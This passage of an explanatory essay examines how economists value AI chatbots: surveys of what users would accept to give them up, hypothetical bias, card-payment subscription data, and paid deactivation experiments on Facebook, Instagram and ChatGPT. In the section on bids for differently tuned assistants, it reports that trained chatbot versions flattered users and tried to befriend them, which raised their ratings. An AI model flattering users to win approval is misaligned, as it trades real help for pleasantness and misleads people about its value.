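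Having a paid subscription added only $2.90, but a subscriber's WTA is already net of the fee. The survey also counted people whose employers paid, who would save nothing by stopping.

The obvious interpretation of the main result is that people who use chatbots more benefit more from them. Someone who has thirty useful exchanges a week loses more in a month without a chatbot than someone who has two. The difference between kinds of use also fits this interpretation. Among people who used chatbots equally often, those who sought information or technical help asked for more money to give them up, and a chatbot can save an hour or solve a problem in both of these uses.

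The same result would appear if frequent users had formed a habit of the kind Becker and Murphy describe, which raises both use and WTA whether or not it makes their lives better. Brynjolfsson (2025), in *GDP-B*, a set of slides on a far larger survey of consumer goods, reports that use and WTA are correlated across products generally. Cigarettes and tobacco have one of the lowest median valuations in that survey because most people don't smoke, but a high mean because smokers value them highly. Few people would conclude that smoking benefits smokers in proportion to the money they ask for to give it up.

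People may also use a chatbot often because they already value it, since those who expect more from a tool open it more often. And some frequent users may need the chatbot because they have stopped practising the skills it replaced. One survey with one price per person cannot separate these explanations. Two questions that the questionnaire left out would help. The first is how much people would want to be paid for a longer break. If users who want $100 to stop for one month want only $150 to stop for six, much of the $100 is probably compensation for the difficulty of the first weeks. The second is whether people wish they used AI less, which would help for the reasons that emerged from the experiment on phone limits.

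In an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), Collis said that the research measures economic well-being, meaning consumer surplus, and distinguished this from well-being more broadly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also say that their total leaves out effects such as "digital addiction" and the loss or gain of expertise.

### Doubts about the answers

Respondents did not have to give up anything, and the questionnaire did not tell them that the deal might be carried out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that hypothetical bias remains a concern, but reply that anonymity at least makes people more honest about using AI, which many prefer to hide. However, someone can be honest about using a chatbot and still not know whether they would give it up for $50. It is also unclear whether hypothetical answers are too high or too low. For Facebook, Collis reports that valuations were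 3.5 times higher when the offers were real.

The survey also used an online panel, and people who take paid online surveys may rely on AI more than most. The researchers answer that they surveyed only AI users and took the number of users from another source. This keeps them from counting too many users, but the users they surveyed could still be unusually keen on AI.

Outside data give a mixed picture. In the Pew Research Center survey (2026), roughly eight in ten chatbot users used chatbots to look for information, close to the 83.5% on the panel. About half of Pew's chatbot users used them daily, so the 44% of the panel who called themselves frequent users does not seem too high.

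A quarter of the panel's members had a paid subscription, an unusually high share. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) examined the card transactions of 174 million American consumers and found that 2.9% were paying for at least one of four major AI services in April 2026. If just over half of consumers use AI, that is about 5% of users, a fifth of the share on the panel. Employer-paid subscriptions and products outside those four must explain some of the difference. If the rest arises because the panel attracted enthusiasts, the average WTA is too high, and the high end of the curve is the most distorted.

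The break lasted one month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that users might need more than twelve times as much to give up AI for a year, in which case the yearly totals are too low. This could well be true of someone who can put off a task for four weeks but not for fifty-two. But a user whose habit fades would need less than twelve times as much, like the one in the earlier example who needed $8 to stop for a month but would have gained from stopping for a year. People also have more time to find substitutes in a year, which would lower the amount they need. Multiplying by twelve assumes that these effects cancel out.

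The wording of the question leaves some doubt about what respondents thought they were giving up. In the body of the paper, the question refers to "all AI tools", but in the questionnaire printed at the end it refers to "any AI tool". Someone who took "any AI tool" to mean one tool of their choice would ask for very little to give it up, as Maya would for a single brand. Egan and colleagues found that consumers increasingly treat the main services as close substitutes, and that between 55% and 80% of a provider's paying customers leave within a year. In the valuation survey, people who used several tools valued AI no more than people who used one, and the brand made no difference either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that answers may also be low because people forget the AI built into search engines and customer service.

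Valuations can vary widely with the survey setting. In the larger survey of consumer goods, people valued ChatGPT alone at a median of $25 a month, about the same as eating bananas or visiting museums, according to Brynjolfsson's slides, which label the figure very preliminary. Those data came from December 2024 and March 2025. In the survey of all AI tools together, the median was $0.52 in December 2024 and $3.39 the following July. One product cannot be worth more to a person than a group of products that includes it, yet the ChatGPT median is about seven times the higher of the two medians for all AI tools. The surveys had different respondents, but a gap this large is a reason not to rely on any single median.

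Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply to most of these doubts by arguing that any bias in the method is likely to be present in every wave, so changes are more informative than levels. Brynjolfsson states the same preference in his slides. The argument works if the bias is proportional. If every answer is double the true value, a reported rise from $98 to $124.50 is really a rise from $49 to $62.25, but the increase is 27% in both cases.

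The argument is weaker if the measurement changes between waves. Collis's slides suggest that the offers may have changed. The users certainly changed, because millions of people started using AI between the surveys, and newcomers may take a hypothetical question more or less seriously than early adopters. The argument also doesn't support claims about the level of surplus, such as the comparison of surplus with revenue.

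Even if the rise in valuations were measured perfectly, it could have two explanations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues credit better models, which is plausible because the models improved a great deal over the period. But valuations would also have risen if people had come to depend more heavily on the same models, and a company that made its chatbot harder to stop using could expect its users' valuations to rise.

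## Valuations backed by real money

A survey respondent can say she would refuse $200 to go without chatbots for a month without having to turn down any money. Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would do for money and what they do when the deal is real. Economists can avoid it by carrying out some of the deals they offer. They can also look at what people already spend, though this leaves out people who use a product's free version.

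### How to make a deal real

Real money alone does not make people answer honestly. If a researcher promised to pay Maya whatever she asked for a month without chatbots, she would ask for more than the $30 she would actually accept. In 1964 Gordon Becker (not the Gary Becker of the addiction model), Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a procedure that removes the incentive to overstate by setting the price at random.

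1. Maya states the smallest payment she would accept.
2. The researcher draws a price at random, say between $0 and $60.
3. If the price is at least what she stated, she gives up chatbots for the month and receives the price drawn. If it is lower, she keeps them and receives nothing.

The table shows what she gains or loses, compared with keeping her chatbots, when they are worth $30 to her.

| Price drawn | She states $30 | She states $50 | She states $10 |
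|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Keeps them: $0 | Keeps them: $0 | Keeps them: $0 |
| $20 | Keeps them: $0 | Keeps them: $0 | Gives them up: −$10 |
| $40 | Gives them up: +$10 | Keeps them: $0 | Gives them up: +$10 |
| $55 | Gives them up: +$25 | Gives them up: +$25 | Gives them up: +$25 |

The price she states affects whether she sells but not how much she gets. If her true value is $30, asking for $50 makes her miss good deals at prices between $30 and $50, and asking for $10 commits her to bad ones between $10 and $30. The procedure is therefore incentive-compatible, meaning that she can't do better than to state her true value.

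However, the penalty for small errors is tiny. If every price from $0 to *M* is equally likely, someone who states *b* when her true value is *v* loses (*b* − *v*)²/(2*M*) on average. With *M* at $60, an error of $20 costs Maya an average of $3.33, but an error of $3 costs less than 8 cents. She therefore has good reason to avoid a wild answer but hardly any reason to work out a precise one. Even an honest answer reflects only what she believes chatbots are worth to her, and she may be mistaken about their effects.

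A simpler method is the enforced offer. As in the chatbot surveys, the researcher offers each respondent a sum to give up the service, and the respondent accepts or refuses. The researcher carries out the choices of a few respondents picked at random, so some people must actually give it up. Respondents can't influence the sum, so again they gain nothing from a false answer. Picking only a few keeps the study cheap but weakens the incentive to answer accurately. If one choice in 200 counts, a person who turns down a deal that would have left her $20 better off loses 10 cents on average.

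### Facebook and other free services

In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis (2018) checked large online surveys against offers of real money to give up Facebook. According to the 2019 *PNAS* version, the researchers told Facebook users that they would carry out the choice of one in every 200 respondents. The median user wanted $48.49 to leave Facebook for a month in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017. In a Dutch university laboratory, the median for a month was about €97 for Facebook and about €536 for WhatsApp, a messaging service that much of Dutch social life depends on.

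They also asked people how much they would need to be paid to give up whole categories of service for a year, but did not enforce the choices. The medians for 2017 were $17,530 for search engines, $8,414 for email and $3,648 for digital maps. Together these come to almost $30,000, a large part of a typical American's yearly income. Such answers are possible because income does not limit willingness to accept (WTA), but few respondents can have had a clear idea of a year without search engines, and researchers could not have enforced one.

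Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that their surveys show convergent validity, meaning that different ways of measuring the same thing broadly agree. But methods can produce similar rankings of goods and still give different dollar amounts. Collis reports that Facebook valuations were 3.5 times higher when the offers were real.

This is the opposite of the usual finding. The best-known general estimate comes from *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005), which compared hypothetical and real valuations across 28 studies of willingness to pay. In the median comparison, the hypothetical value was 1.35 times the real one, and in a few it was many times higher.

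The two results are compatible, because in a hypothetical question both the good and the money are imaginary. Someone asked what she would pay can picture the good more easily than the loss of money, so she offers too much. Someone asked what she would accept may picture the money more easily than a month of missed messages, so she asks for too little. When the offer is real, she may also ask for more because she dislikes being monitored or doubts that the researcher will pay.

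Dividing the chatbot valuations by 1.35 would therefore be a mistake. If chatbots resembled Facebook, the real median would be about $40 a month, not about $11. But Facebook users had years of photographs and friendships at stake, and a single comparison for one product is weak grounds for correcting the figures for another.

### Bids for differently tuned assistants

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people from 52 countries to bid on four versions of a chatbot in September 2025. The participants had all rated chatbot answers for a study two years earlier. The first version was a standard Llama model, which Meta makes available for others to adapt. The researchers trained the second on everyone's pooled ratings from the earlier study, and the third on the same ratings but let it adapt to each person's own. The fourth received a written description of the user and no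 extra training.

Each participant talked with all four versions side by side, without knowing which was which, for at least two minutes. They did this four times, on subjects including a controversial topic and their own emotional well-being. After each round they ranked and rated the versions and then stated the most they would pay for a week's subscription to each, from $0 to $10.

The bidding followed the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure for buyers, except that the price was the cost of providing the service instead of a random amount. According to the instructions, the researchers would pick one version and sell access at cost to anyone who bid at least that much. In one practice question, a bidder offers $3 for a version that costs $4, and there is no sale. In another, a bidder offers $8 for a version that costs $3 and gets the subscription for $3.

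The sale never took place. At the end of the study, Kirk and colleagues told participants that they could not supply subscriptions, for technical and ethical reasons, and their paper calls the bids hypothetical. But participants had read instructions for a real sale before they bid, so their bids probably fall somewhere between survey answers and purchases.

The average bid was $2.96 a week and the median $2.50, while 18.2% of bids were zero. The differences between versions were small.

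| Version | Bid compared with the standard model | Rating out of 100 compared with the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted to the person's own ratings | $0.43 higher | 5.8 higher |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | $0.33 higher | 4.3 higher |
| Given a description of the user | $0.22 lower | 3.6 lower |

The versions ranked in the same order by bids as by ratings, and an individual's favourite was the same on both measures in 72.3% of cases. The 10-cent difference between the two best versions could be due to chance.

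People's behaviour was a much poorer guide to their preferences. Kirk and colleagues recorded which version people turned to first after the opening answers, and how much they wrote to each. These measures matched people's stated favourites only 30% to 39% of the time, compared with about 25% for picking at random among the four. On average, participants sent the best-liked version only a tenth of a message more per conversation than the standard one. The setting was an odd one for measuring engagement, because participants had two minutes in a four-panel window and instructions to try every version. Still, a company with only the message counts would have learned very little about what these people preferred.

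The agreement between bids and ratings offers limited reassurance, because the same people gave both within a few minutes and the same faults could have raised both. The two trained versions flattered users more and tried harder to befriend them, and answers with more of either trait earned higher ratings even when they were no longer than other answers. A bid placed after a pleasant conversation cannot show whether the assistant helped the user or was only pleasant to talk to.

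The bids are also more useful for comparing versions than for valuing any one of them. About 60% of the variation in bids came from some people bidding more than others for everything, compared with 23% for ratings. People who misunderstood the rules also bid more. Bids were 50 cents lower for each of the two practice questions about the price that a participant answered correctly. Yet the premiums of $0.43 and $0.33 stayed the same when the researchers controlled for understanding.

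### What people pay by card

Card payments have no hypothetical bias. Egan and colleagues, whose figure of 2.9% of American consumers paying for AI in April 2026 appeared in the previous section, used 114 billion transactions from the payments company Fiserv, dating from January 2021 onwards. According to *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026), the researchers kept only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, to be fairly sure of seeing that person's main card. This cut the sample from 174 million consumers to 82 million.

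2.4% of consumers paid OpenAI and 0.5% paid Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Nearly all of them were on plans that cost $30 a month or less. People earning over $200,000 a year were 1.7 times as likely to pay as those earning under $50,000. If the poorer group were no more likely to pay than the average consumer, at most about 5% of the richer group paid, so lack of money cannot be the main reason most people do not subscribe.

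Other counts are of similar size. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* reports data from PNC Bank, and Michigan Public (2026) reports data from the Bank of America Institute. PYMNTS's *AI Power Users Spend Like Small Businesses* (2026) gives a higher American figure. For Britain, Nikhil Datta, Peter John Lambert and Patrick Schneider analysed bank and card transactions, and the University of Warwick's *UK consumer spending on AI now over £1 billion per year* (2026) summarises their study.

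| Source | Group | Share paying for AI |
|---|---|---|
| PNC, in CBS News | US households | About 2% |
| Bank of America, in Michigan Public | US households, February 2026 | About 3% |
| Egan and colleagues | US consumers, April 2026 | 2.9% |
| PYMNTS | US consumers, published October 2026 | 4.5% |
| Datta and colleagues, in University of Warwick | UK adults, published November 2026 | About 5% |

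The British figure may be higher partly because it includes estimates of subscriptions bought through mobile app stores, which can be missing from American card records. It is also more recent, and the number of British subscribers has been doubling roughly every year. British subscription rates also rise with income, but they vary far more by occupation. The top fifth of earners subscribe at nearly twice the rate of the bottom fifth, while people in office jobs such as academic and IT work (16%) subscribe at more than six times the rate of nurses and midwives (2.5%). Datta infers that people subscribe partly for what the tools can do at work, which is some evidence of practical benefit.

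Many American subscribers soon leave. Faisal (2026) reports in *Harvard Study*, a news report on the work of Egan and colleagues, that 77% of OpenAI's first-time subscribers are still paying after one month, 55% after six and about 45% after a year. Anthropic keeps about 30% for a year, while Netflix and Spotify keep roughly 70% in the same data. Most of OpenAI's losses come in the first six months, and about four in five of the subscribers who stay that long stay another six, so much of the turnover is probably people trying the product and deciding against it. Their decisions are better informed than survey answers because they have used both the paid and free versions.

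PNC, in contrast, found little turnover and described AI subscriptions as "getting stickier". Both findings could be right if the bank tracks whether a household pays for any AI service. A household that switches from ChatGPT to Claude stops paying OpenAI but still pays for AI. Egan and colleagues found that such switching rises around major model releases.

Subscribers are also very sensitive to price. Faisal reports that Egan and colleagues estimate a 10% price rise would cut demand by 46%. This is an elasticity (the percentage change in demand for each 1% rise in price) of about −4.6. If a $20 plan rose by $2 a month, nearly half of its subscribers would leave. To them, the plan is worth between $20 and $22 a month more than their next best option, which may be a rival or a free version.

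The elasticity gives a rough estimate of the surplus on a $20 plan, but the estimate depends on how demand falls as the price rises further. If demand falls in a straight line, the average subscriber's surplus is 20/(2 × 4.6), or $2.17 a month. If each extra dollar makes the same fraction of the remaining subscribers cancel, it is 20/4.6, or $4.35. If the elasticity is the same at every price, it is 20/(4.6 − 1), or $5.56. A small group of devoted users could raise the average above all three estimates, but a typical subscriber seems to gain only a few dollars a month from having this plan instead of the next best option.

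Egan and colleagues also use a model of demand that allows for differences in taste. A person who pays for both ChatGPT and Claude may like AI in general, or may find that each makes the other more useful. The model can separate these explanations because the card data follow the same people over time. General taste is the main explanation. People who value one company's product tend to value the others', but having one makes a second less valuable. 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the correlation between tastes for OpenAI and for Anthropic as 0.89, where 1 would mean they always go together.

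Companies in this position cannot raise prices much without losing customers to each other. Egan and colleagues therefore expect consumers to keep a large share of the surplus from AI, unless one company's models become clearly better than the rest. This supports the chatbot survey's conclusion that users get most of the value, but not its $172 billion figure, because users could be getting a large share of a much smaller total.

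### Low payment and high valuations

Few people pay for chatbots, but the average user asks for $124.50 to give them up for a month. Maya's case shows how both can be true. Her first three answers come from the opening section, and the last is new.

| Question | Maya's answer, per month |
|---|---|
| What would she accept to give up all chatbots? | $30 |
| What would she pay if no chatbot were free? | $12 |
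| What would she accept to give up one brand? | $3 |
| What would she pay to upgrade from a free version to a paid one? | $2 |

A person who uses free chatbots can value them at $30 in a survey and spend nothing on them. She may decline a $20 plan because the upgrade is worth only $2 to her, but that doesn't show how much she values the free version. If she did subscribe and then switched to a rival, the first company's retention would fall even though she still got the full benefit of AI. Michigan Public quotes a woman who spends $40 a month on two subscriptions and thinks free AI is good enough for most people. If she is right, low spending reflects how good the free versions are.

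The gap between WTA and WTP also plays a part, and it is harder to explain by differences in what people are valuing. The free versions explain why Maya will not pay $20 for an upgrade, but not why she would pay only $12 to keep chatbots she would not give up for less than $30. Sunstein's survey found a twentyfold gap for Facebook. If WTP is the better measure of benefit for such products, the chatbot valuations could be far too high even if every respondent answered honestly.

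The highest survey answers are the hardest to reconcile with the card data. On the fitted curve from March 2026, about 24% of users would refuse $200 to give up AI for a month. People who depend on AI that much would presumably get more than $20 of value from stronger models and higher usage limits, yet only about 5% of users appear as payers in the card records. Employers may be paying for many of the rest. But among otherwise similar people, having a subscription raised the median valuation by only $2.90. If the high answers reflected real dependence, the gap between people who pay and people who don't would probably be larger.

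The survey panel of Brynjolfsson and colleagues may also have contained too many subscribers, since 25.5% of its members reported a paid plan, including plans their employers paid for. The effect on the average valuation depends on how much more subscribers value AI than other users do. Suppose only 5% of the panel should have been subscribers. If subscribers value AI twice as much as other users, correcting the mix lowers the mean from $124.50 to about $104 and the national total from $172 billion to about $144 billion. If they value it five times as much, the mean falls to about $74 and the total to about $102 billion. Both corrections are too large, because the 5% leaves out subscribers whose employers pay. Correcting for an unrepresentative panel could therefore lower the estimate considerably, but it could not by itself bring the total close to what consumers spend.

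Enforced offers would be a more direct test. Researchers could ask half of a sample the hypothetical question and the other half the same question with a real chance of payment, using offers of $200 and $500, where most of the estimated value lies. If far more people accepted when the money was real, the surveys would be overstating how much users need to be paid to stop. The Facebook result suggests that the surveys could just as well be understating it.

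Prices could provide another test if the main companies all ended free access at about the same time. If hardly anyone then paid even $5 a month, the high valuations would depend entirely on the gap between willingness to accept and willingness to pay, and it would be hard to argue that the typical user gained much. If only one company ended free access, its users would move to a rival, and the test would show no more than the card data already do.

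## Experiments that pay people to stop using a product

When researchers carry out an enforced offer, some people go without the product for a while. A valuation study can end there, because it has already measured how much money users will accept to stop, but a deactivation experiment also studies the effects of the break. Researchers pay randomly chosen users to stop, then compare their mood, how they spend their time and their later use of the product with those of other users.

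The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Researchers recruit people who already use the product and ask what they would accept to stop, or whether they would take a fixed sum.
2. Those who are willing answer questions about their mood and daily life.
3. A lottery assigns some of them to a long break and the others to a short one, at the same rate of pay.
4. The researchers block the product or monitor accounts, and pay the people who stay away.
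5. Both groups answer the same questions again when the long break ends, and sometimes some weeks later.

The lottery matters because heavy users differ from light users in many other ways, and a person may turn to a chatbot because she is already lonely. Without the control group's short break, only one group would feel that it was in a study about quitting, and its members might give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

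This design can test a valuation because the same people first put a price on the break and then take it. Maya's price of $30 for a month without chatbots depends partly on how she expects that month to go. Afterward, a researcher can ask what she would want for a second month, and she can answer from experience.

A second valuation could also distinguish between the two invented users who each wanted $8 to give up an AI tool for a month, although adopting it had left one of them worse off. A month with the tool was worth $98 to him, and the second month without it was worth $95. If resuming would immediately give him a $98 month again, he would ask for only $3 to stay away for that second month. The user who had gained from the tool would ask for $8 again. Valuations can change for other reasons, so the researcher also has to survey the control group twice.

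### Facebook in 2018

The best-known experiment of this kind, whose results puzzled Sunstein, is reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020). The researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those who left were happier and less well informed. They spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends, and their political views were less polarised.

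The median payment people required to stay off Facebook for a month fell from $100 to about $86 when they were asked again, and Allcott and colleagues infer that the usual measures may overstate consumer surplus. If chatbot valuations fell by the same 14%, the $172 billion estimate for American users would drop to about $148 billion. This correction is modest, and it may be too small if people anchored their second answer on their first.

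Participants also used Facebook much less after the payments ended. They may have learned how Facebook affected them and acted on it, or their habit may simply have weakened. Since they had also been happier without Facebook, either explanation suggests that some of their earlier use did them little good.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025; journal version 2026) describes a far larger experiment of the same kind, run before the 2020 US presidential election. Meta, which owns both platforms, placed invitations at the top of users' feeds, and people willing to stop for $25 a week could enrol. The researchers offered 27% of participants $150 to stay away for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay away for one. Meta deactivated the accounts itself and could see who came back. Some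 Meta employees were co-authors, but the academics, whom Meta did not pay, had the final say over the analysis and the text.

The surveys asked how much of the past four weeks people had felt happy, depressed or anxious. The economists combined the answers into an index and measured effects on it in standard deviations (SD), where 0.1 SD is a tenth of the typical spread between people.

| | Facebook | Instagram |
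|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Improvement in mood | 0.060 SD | 0.041 SD |
| Fall in daily use of the platform | 37 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Fall in daily use of all phone apps | 9 minutes | None detectable |
| Group with the clearest improvement | People aged 35 and over | Women aged 18 to 24 |

These mood figures are estimates for a complete break, but on a typical day 15% to 20% of the people paid to stop still used the platform, compared with about 90% of the control group. To adjust for this, the economists gave each person a deactivation score of 1 − *U*/*Ū*, where *U* is the share of days on which that person used the platform and *Ū* is the control group's average. Someone who used it half as often as the control average scored 0.5. For Facebook, assignment to the long break raised the average score by 0.871. The two groups' moods differed by about 0.052 SD, and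 dividing that by 0.871 gives the 0.060 SD estimate.

These effects are small. A complete break from Facebook would move a person from the 50th percentile of mood to just above the 52nd. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by 0.27 SD on average, more than four times as much. The Instagram result is also uncertain. The economists had registered 61 main outcomes, most of them political. With so many outcomes, a few will look significant by chance. After they adjusted for this, the Instagram effect no longer met the threshold they had set in advance.

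Phone logs show that about three quarters of the time people saved by leaving Facebook, and all of the time they saved by leaving Instagram, went to other apps. The mood effects therefore mostly compare using Facebook or Instagram with using other apps, rather than with spending time with friends. People in the 2018 study reported a larger shift to offline life, but they may have overestimated it, which is a reason for caution about self-reported socialising in any later trial.

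Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The average improvement, weighted by precision, was 0.11 SD, nearly twice the new Facebook figure. The smallest and largest results, 0.02 and 0.47 SD, came from studies of about 150 people each. Allcott and colleagues also worked out what they would have concluded without a lottery, by comparing heavier and lighter users or by following the same people over time. Those methods erred in unpredictable directions, sometimes making a harm look like a benefit. Surveys that compare the moods of heavier and lighter chatbot users could easily go wrong in the same way.

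### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, applied the design to ChatGPT between May and July 2026. Dora Zhao, a doctoral student at Stanford University, told Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, that other researchers had mostly run trials that add AI use to people's lives. But assistants were already common, she said, and her team wanted to know the effects of sustained use.

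The 625 participants were Americans recruited through Prolific. All of them had used ChatGPT as their main assistant for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.7% of them, and only 3.2% of their past chats concerned relationships or personal reflection.

A lottery assigned 306 people to go fourteen days without any AI assistant and 319 people to go one day without one. Both groups were paid at a rate of $40 a week, so participants earned $80 for the long break and $5.71 for the short one. They installed a Chrome extension that blocked 36 AI websites and checked the recent conversations in their ChatGPT accounts, including those held on a phone. The researchers could not detect the use of other companies' phone apps unless participants reported it.

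After two weeks, loneliness was 0.10 SD lower in the fourteen-day group than in the control group, and it was 0.16 SD lower in the follow-up survey two weeks after people had gone back to AI. In daily surveys, the fourteen-day group also reported meeting more people in person and spending more time socialising. Some wrote that they had asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues when they would normally have asked a chatbot. The fall in loneliness was larger among people who had used ChatGPT for longer.

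Zhao and colleagues suggest that asking for help is itself a form of contact. Someone who asks her mother how long to roast a chicken also gets a conversation, which she would miss if she asked a chatbot. If they are right, people who use chatbots can lose some of this contact without noticing. In the Pew survey, the most common view was that chatbots neither help nor hurt relationships, but a person could sincerely say so after losing a few short conversations a week. Maya's $30 would not reflect this loss either.

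The trial detected no change in emotional state, general well-being or working time. The mood result is only weak evidence that the break had no effect, because the trial was too small to detect an effect the size of Facebook's. The published estimate for emotional state is 0.076 SD, with a *p*-value of 0.294 (the probability of a result at least this far from zero if there were no effect). This implies a range of plausible effects from about −0.07 to 0.22 SD, so the break could have slightly worsened mood or improved it several times as much as leaving Facebook did. Dolan notes that the researchers chose their sample size to detect effects of 0.30 SD. To detect 0.06 SD equally well, they would have needed about 25 times as many people, roughly the number in the Instagram experiment.

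The same weakness affects the loneliness result. Small trials usually fail to detect small effects, and the statistically significant estimates they do produce tend to be too large. Loneliness was one of four primary outcomes, and its *p*-value was 0.03. If the break had affected none of the four, and the four were independent, at least one would still have had a *p*-value that low about 11% of the time. The follow-up result, with a *p*-value of 0.02, adds some support, but less than a new sample would, because it comes from the same people. The estimated benefit rose from 0.10 to 0.16, but that rise is well within the margin of error and is not evidence that the benefit grew.

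Zhao and colleagues also departed from their registered analysis. They had planned to compare the groups at the end of the break, adjusting for each person's starting level, but their main results use all the surveys along the way and account for demographic characteristics. Both changes are reasonable ways to gain precision, and the team says that a version closer to the plan gave estimates similar in size and direction. But a result with a *p*-value of 0.03 could lose statistical significance even if the estimate's size and direction stayed similar.

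Another concern is that many more people dropped out of one group than of the other.

| | Fourteen-day group | One-day group |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 306 | 319 |
| Completed the final survey | 263 (85.9%) | 237 (74.3%) |
| Of these, kept fully to the break | 214 (81.4%) | 217 (91.6%) |

Control participants had little money left to earn after their single day, which probably explains why a quarter of them left. The gap in completion was nearly 12 percentage points, compared with about 2 in the 2020 election study. This could distort the comparison if the controls who left were becoming less lonely than those who stayed, but a rough calculation suggests that it did not create the whole effect. If the extra dropouts caused the bias, their loneliness would have had to fall by about 0.74 SD more than that of the remaining controls to produce a false effect of 0.10 SD, which is implausibly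 large. A difference of 0.3 SD is more plausible and would account for 0.04 of the 0.10.

Zhao and colleagues also report that people used AI less after the break, but each of their two kinds of evidence has a weakness. The usage logs come only from 172 members of the fourteen-day group who agreed to share them. They compare the two weeks before the break with the two weeks after it, so a fall in use could be due to something else that changed between May and July, such as the end of the academic year. The self-reports allow a comparison with the control group, but they depend on people's memory of how many messages they sent and how long they spent. Logs from both groups would have avoided both problems. After a break from Facebook, people used it less and also put a lower price on it. Zhao and colleagues do not list a second valuation among their outcomes, so their trial cannot show whether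 two weeks without ChatGPT changed what people thought it was worth.

OpenAI funded part of the payments to participants through a grant programme for mental health research. It had no role in the design or analysis, and the researchers had decided to study ChatGPT before they received the grant.

### Who agrees to stop

Everyone in the ChatGPT trial had said that they would give up AI for $40 a week, so the trial excluded anyone who would have refused, such as a freelance programmer who would lose a client without it. On the curve fitted to the chatbot survey of March 2026, about a quarter of users would refuse that amount (about $173 a month), and they account for nearly nine tenths of the estimated national surplus. If the survey is even roughly right, the trial provides almost no information about the people who receive most of the benefit.

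The trial's recruitment figures appear to offer a check on the survey. Of the 7,900 ChatGPT users the researchers screened, 2,895 (37%) were willing to stop for $40 a week, about half the 75% that the survey curve predicts. Taken at face value, the gap suggests that people value chatbots far more when the offer is real than when it is hypothetical, as they did with Facebook.

But 37% can't be treated as the acceptance rate, because Zhao and colleagues don't report how many people they asked. The rate would be 37% if they asked all 7,900, but more than 80% if they asked only 3,500. It is also unclear who the 2,895 are. Zhao and colleagues describe them as "also willing" to take the payment, after listing four other requirements about how participants used ChatGPT and which browser they had. But they then say that 1,250 people met the criteria and received an invitation, so the 2,895 can't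 all have met every requirement. They may be everyone who accepted the payment, whatever their other answers, or only those who accepted after passing some earlier questions. The figure shows that at least 2,895 ChatGPT users were willing to take the payment, but it neither supports nor contradicts any survey.

Even with a known denominator, the comparison would be rough. The trial's offer covered two weeks and came with a browser extension and many questionnaires. Some people would refuse because they disliked the monitoring, and others might accept because they already wanted to use AI less. Those who already wanted to cut back could make a break look more beneficial than it would be for the average user.

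Selection was also severe in the social media experiments, though for a different reason. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users in 2020, and 673,388 clicked on the invitation. Only 43,249 were willing to stop, gave their consent and enrolled, and fewer than half of those ended up in the main sample. Most people dropped out at the first step, probably because they ignore survey invitations, which has little to do with how much they value Facebook. The economists gave more weight to the kinds of people who were scarce in the sample. This can correct for recorded characteristics such as age or political views, but not for the absence of people who need the product so much that none of them enrol.

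### Four working days without language models

A small diary study describes what such people might lose. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked frequent users in South Korea to go without large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for four working days. They analysed the diaries of six students, a developer, a DJ, an English teacher and a content creator. Each of the ten received about $48, wrote at least five entries a day about moments when they wanted to use a model, and gave an interview at the end. The study had no control group, and the researchers had chosen people who depended on these tools, so it can show what kinds of effect occur but not how common they are.

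Several participants put tasks off or dropped them. One graduate student postponed work until the study was over and stopped polishing the English in messages to a professor. Another participant gave up organising information that a model normally handled. The English teacher took so much longer to find materials that she or he had to work overtime. People often underestimated how long their tasks would take, which suggests that they hadn't known how much time the models were saving them and that their valuations before the break were therefore too low.

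Participants also noticed gains. They said that they understood their work better when they had to build the argument themselves, and that the results felt more like their own. Most had come to see asking other people for help as a burden on those people, but two who did ask found human help better than a model's. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' report that their American participants had more contact with other people during the break.

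One undergraduate said she would not have joined if a coding assignment had been due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. Selection can therefore depend on when people are asked as well as who they are. If people agree to stop only in weeks when stopping is easy, an experiment will understate what the product is worth to them over a year, even if they are otherwise typical users.

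### Work output, longer breaks and stopping together

Zhao and colleagues recorded how long people worked and what kinds of work they did, but not how much they finished. Someone could work the same eight hours without a chatbot and complete half as much. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the trial measured a possible side effect but not the main benefit they were seeking. The 0.10 SD fall in loneliness therefore does not show whether ChatGPT benefits them. To find out, a researcher would need an independent measure of output, such as the number of support requests an employee resolves, and a way to weigh lost output against reduced loneliness. A second valuation would partly meet the latter need, because participants would set it after experiencing both effects.

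A break of two weeks, or even six, can also overstate or understate the effects of a longer one. People eventually have to do the tasks they put off for a fortnight, so the harm from a short break would grow if it continued. But a user with a habit suffers most at the beginning, like the hypothetical user who was ahead by his fourth month without the tool. People also need time to find other help or recover a skill. The loneliness result could be mostly novelty, or the start of a change that takes months. An experimenter could assign different people to breaks of two weeks, two months and six months, but the longer breaks would cost more and drive away even more of the people who depend on AI at work.

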